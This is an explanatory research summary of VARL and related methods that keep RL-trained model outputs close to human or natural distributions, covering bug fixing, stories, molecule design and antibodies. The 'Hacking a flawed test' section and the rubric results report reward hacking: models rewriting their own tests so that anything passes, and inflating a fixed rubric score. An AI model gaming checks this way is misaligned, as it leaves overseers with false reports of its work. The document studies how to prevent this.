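KL penalties and quantilizers keep outputs close to a base model, which only approximates how careful people work. A more direct approach is to compare a model's outputs with human work during training. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani and colleagues do this with VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). VARL keeps RLVR's automatic check and adds a second model, the *discriminator*, which learns to tell human outputs from model outputs. A valid output gets more reward if the discriminator rates it as more likely to be human.

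### How VARL works

The discriminator starts as a copy of the model in training, with an added layer that outputs a probability. Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers to each of 128 tasks, and the check runs on every answer.
2. For each answer that passed, the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that it is human.
3. An answer that passed earns $D$ as its reward, and one that failed earns nothing.
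4. The discriminator trains on human answers and on model answers that passed, so it keeps up with the model's changing habits.
5. The RLVR algorithm GRPO makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

Let $\rho$ be the share of human outputs that are of some kind, and $\pi$ the same share among the model's valid outputs. If the discriminator sees equal numbers from both sources, its best estimate for that kind is

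$$D=\frac{\rho}{\rho+\pi}.$$

Suppose 90% of human bug fixes are short, but only 40% of the model's valid fixes are. A short fix then gets a reward of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4) = 0.69 and a long one gets 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6) = 0.14, so training makes short fixes more common. If the model wrote only short fixes, they would get 0.47, while a rare long one would get almost 1. The two rewards are equal, at 0.5, only when 90% of the model's fixes are short. VARL therefore trains the model towards the human mix of short and long fixes, whereas a penalty on edit size always favours the shorter fix.

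### Why the rewards multiply

The average reward is the pass rate times the average $D$ among valid outputs. With an ideal discriminator, Damani and colleagues show that the second factor equals

$$\frac12-\frac14\sum\frac{(\rho-\pi)^2}{\rho+\pi},$$

where the sum runs over all kinds of output. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the two distributions match, and it is zero when they have nothing in common.

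With multiplication, a wrong answer scores zero, however human it looks. But a less accurate model can still have a higher average score. In the example, a model that always passes but makes only 40% of its fixes short averages 0.36, while a model that matches the human mix and passes 75% of the time averages 0.375.

Adding the two rewards would be riskier than multiplying them when the check has a flaw. An answer that exploits the flaw would earn at least 1 even if the discriminator gave it zero probability of being human, while an honest answer that fails the check would earn less than 1. If the rewards are multiplied, the exploit earns almost nothing once the discriminator can classify it as non-human. In the experiments, this choice made little difference to bug fixing but a large difference in a task with flawed tests.

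Another option would be to reward valid outputs with the log odds, $\ln(D/(1-D))$. The long fix would then get −1.8, so the model would get a higher reward, zero, by failing the tests.

### What the discriminator reads

A *feature map* decides which parts of an output reach the discriminator. In VARL's three tasks, it works like this:

| Task | Model in training | Examples to match | What the discriminator reads |
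|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | Qwen2.5-7B | 22,000 human fixes to competition programs | The problem, the faulty program and the fixed one |
| Stories | Llama-3.1-8B | 25,000 popular stories from Reddit | Summaries of each story's plot, style and tone |
| Flawed tests | Qwen2.5-3B | Solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini to 15,000 puzzles | The submitted files |

The map leaves out the model's reasoning in the first and third tasks, so the model can reason in whatever way works best.

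For stories, the discriminator sees summaries written by another language model. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full stories instead, it relied heavily on length. The model's stories swung between long and short, and they scored lower on quality.

Shortcuts like this are easy to find. *SV-Detect* (2026) trained a simple classifier on counts of surface cues, such as dashes, bold text and words like "moreover". Given one human text and one machine text, the classifier ranked them correctly 76–82% of the time on one benchmark and 88–91% on another.

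### Bug fixes and stories

In the bug-fixing task, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% on 500 test programs, and its edits were about as large as human ones. Plain RLVR was about as accurate but rewrote programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. Training only to imitate the human fixes led to small edits but didn't reliably fix the bugs. VARL needed thousands of human fixes but, unlike Zhu and colleagues' penalty on excess editing, didn't require the smallest fix for each bug to be known.

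The story task has no pass-or-fail check. A language model compared each story with a human-written story for the same prompt, and the reward depended on which one it chose. A stronger judge, GPT-5.5, then evaluated the results.

VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. RLVR won slightly more often, but its stories were much less varied. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. Across 15 features, VARL's stories were closer to the human distribution than RLVR's. This is partly expected, because the features included tone and pacing, and the summaries given to the discriminator described similar features.

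### Hacking a flawed test

In the third task, the model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. It returns two files, its solution and the test that checks it. The model is supposed to leave the test unchanged, but it can rewrite the test to accept anything.

The model trained with plain RLVR soon stopped solving puzzles and rewrote the test instead. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as the accuracy from training with a test the model could not change. Hacking under VARL increased briefly around step 30, then fell to 1% by the end of training, presumably because the discriminator had learned to recognize it.

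Damani and colleagues also tried RLVR with KL penalties toward a model that had first learned to imitate the examples. They used weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and the hacking rate stayed above 96% with all three. They attribute this to the KL penalty working on tokens, while hacking is a property of the whole output. A hacked answer can reuse most of the reference model's wording and so have a low divergence.

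That explanation seems incomplete, because the divergence of a whole output is the sum of the divergences of its tokens. If the reference model hacked 1% of the time, raising this to 96% would take at least 4.25 nats, however much wording the answers share. At a weight of 0.01, the heaviest tested, the penalty for 4.25 nats is only 0.04 points, while hacking raises the pass rate by up to 0.8. Cancelling that gain would take a weight of about 0.19, nearly 20 times as heavy. Raising honest accuracy from 20% to 60% can take as little as 0.38 nats, so a heavier penalty might have discouraged hacking and still allowed honest progress.

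The story results are stronger evidence against KL penalties. A penalty weight of 0.01 already limited the improvement in quality, yet the stories were still less human-like than VARL's. But this was partly due to the reference model, because imitation training had made its stories loop and moved them further from the human distribution. Damani and colleagues did not compare VARL with KL penalties on bug fixing.

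It is hard to say how far the result on hacking generalizes. The models were small, and the hack was easy to spot because it changed a file that should have stayed the same, so comparing that file with the original would have caught it. A program with special cases for the test inputs can look much more like ordinary code. Damani and colleagues say that VARL will not always prevent reward hacking.

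### Matching measured features of style

Some properties of style are easy to compute, so a program can compare them with human text without a discriminator. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3.5-27B to write sections of research papers, story passages and Wikipedia articles. Another language model scored the writing against a rubric designed to rate expert human text above model text.

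They then tested a second reward based on 12 features, apparently on the story task. A feature gets full credit if its value is within one standard deviation of its value in the human author's version of the same passage. Credit falls steadily beyond that and reaches its minimum at four standard deviations. The rubric score is multiplied by the average credit.

| | Human | Before training | Rubric only | Rubric and features |
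|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Dashes per 100 words | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Distinct words, as a share of all words | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Average feature credit | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Training on the rubric alone doubled sentence length. The second reward reversed most of that drift without lowering the rubric score. It did not restore the variety of words, perhaps because a small shift still earns full credit.

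Comparing each output with a single human text can also reward outputs unlike any human text, a problem VARL avoids. Suppose half of all human passages contain no dialogue and the other half are 60% dialogue, and the model can't predict which kind the author wrote. The standard deviation is then 30 points, so a passage with 30% dialogue always earns full credit, while a passage with no dialogue earns it only half the time. Matching the whole distribution would instead reward a mix of the two kinds of passage.

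Using several references reduces this problem. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reward a model for using the same key terms as a reference answer and for passing small programs that check features like length and formatting. They use three references and count the best match for each key point. On five benchmarks of open-ended tasks, a 3B model trained this way averaged 31.1 points, versus 28.8 for one trained with a conventional reward model. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, so the method preserves that model's style rather than people's.

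### Staying near known molecules

Drug designers face a similar problem when they optimize a molecule against a model that predicts its properties. Takizawa, Mori and colleagues (2025), in *Safe model based optimization balancing exploration and reliability for protein sequence design*, tested a remedy in the laboratory. They wanted an antibody that binds more strongly to its target. Their prediction model gives each sequence an expected binding strength $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$, which grows as the sequence becomes less like the variants already measured. They maximized

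$$\rho\,\mu-\sigma,$$

where $\rho$ here is a weight that sets how much risk to accept. The penalty keeps designs close to measured variants, which need not be natural ones.

The unchecked property was *expression*, meaning how much of the antibody cells produce. Takizawa and colleagues made the 48 highest-scoring designs from a search with the penalty and 48 from a search without it. Cells produced almost all of the penalized designs, but they produced so little of the others that nobody could measure how well those antibodies bound. Five of the penalized designs bound more strongly than any variant in the original data.

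Expression probably held up because the designs stayed close to measured variants, which cells had to produce before anyone could measure their binding. The study covers only one antibody, but it shows a penalty protecting a real property that was not part of the score. In a separate computer test on a fluorescent protein, the penalty caused no significant loss of predicted brightness.

*PairIT* (2026) penalized distance from a starting molecule. Without the penalty, training produced molecules that the prediction model overrated and that looked almost nothing like the starting one. The share of molecules that were valid, new and improved fell to 0% on one task and 22% on another. Rejecting all molecules below a similarity limit also worked, but it slightly reduced predicted activity.

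Other designers retrain the scoring model during optimization, as VARL does with its discriminator. *Fairness Definitions and Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drug Discovery* (2026) describes QADD, a system that repeatedly trains its quality model on the poor molecules that optimization finds.

Optimization doesn't always lead to unnatural designs. *ProteinZero* (2025) used reinforcement learning to design proteins and then scored them with a separate model of protein sequences. They scored as more plausible than designs from InstructPLM, an existing protein design model. These scores are computer estimates and don't directly measure whether cells can make the proteins.

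### Faults that matching misses or copies

A discriminator can protect only properties that are visible in its input. VARL's story discriminator received summaries, so it could not detect a change in punctuation. The bug-fixing discriminator received the code but never ran it, so a slow program that looked normal could pass unnoticed.

Rare faults are hard for a discriminator to learn to recognize, even when they are visible. If a fault appears in 1% of a model's outputs and never in human ones, recognizing it raises the discriminator's best possible accuracy only from 50% to 50.5%. The discriminator may therefore need a lot of training to detect the fault, even if it is serious.

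A model can also exploit a comparison that never changes. In Li and colleagues' work on research papers, a first round of training raised the model's score on the training rubric from 8.1 to 11.0, on a scale where human text scores 10. Its score on a second rubric, which it had not trained on, fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Adding the second rubric to the training brought that score back to 10.4.

Constantly retraining the discriminator can make training unstable, because the model and the discriminator keep adjusting to each other and may repeat the same changes without improving. Damani and colleagues trained the discriminator for 20 steps before training the model, and stopped updating it whenever its accuracy on new outputs reached 80%. They also mixed old model outputs into its training data so that it would still detect earlier faults. These measures reduced the instability but did not remove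 it.

Matching also copies the faults in the examples, just as a KL penalty preserves the base model's faults. In the flawed-test task, 10% of o4-mini's solutions were hacks, so the final rate of 1% was lower than exact matching would have produced. Perhaps this was because the model's hacks looked different from o4-mini's, but relying on such a difference elsewhere would be unwise.

Selecting examples carefully helps. Li and colleagues scored human papers of varying quality against the rubric they learned from expert writing. The best papers beat GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, but the weakest beat it by only 0.37, so ordinary human writing would have given a strong model little to learn from.

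### When the best output is unusual

Matching typical outputs makes it hard for a model to adopt an unusual solution, even a much better one. Suppose the reward is a numerical score multiplied by $D$, and an ideal discriminator retrains after every step. Training then settles where every kind of output the model uses earns the same. Common outputs with a score of 1 earn about 0.5. A rare kind with a score of $r$ must satisfy

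$$r\,\frac{\rho}{\rho+\pi}=0.5,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=(2r-1)\,\rho.$$

If people use a certain design once in 1,000 times and it scores twice as high as the usual ones, the model will use it three times in 1,000. If it scores ten times as high, the model will still use it only 19 times in 1,000, and the model will never use a design that people never use.

The feature map can reduce this loss by hiding the properties that ought to improve from the discriminator. In the puzzle task, the discriminator did not receive the reasoning, and the model learned to search through many more possible solutions than before. But anything hidden from the discriminator can also get worse without affecting the reward.

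Staying close to known variants of emibetuzumab, an antibody that had reached clinical trials, would probably have meant missing better ones. Emibetuzumab binds strongly to its target but also sticks to other molecules, and improving either its affinity or its specificity tends to worsen the other. *Co-optimization of therapeutic antibody affinity and specificity using machine learning models* predicted new mutations that would improve the combination beyond what was possible in the original set of variants.
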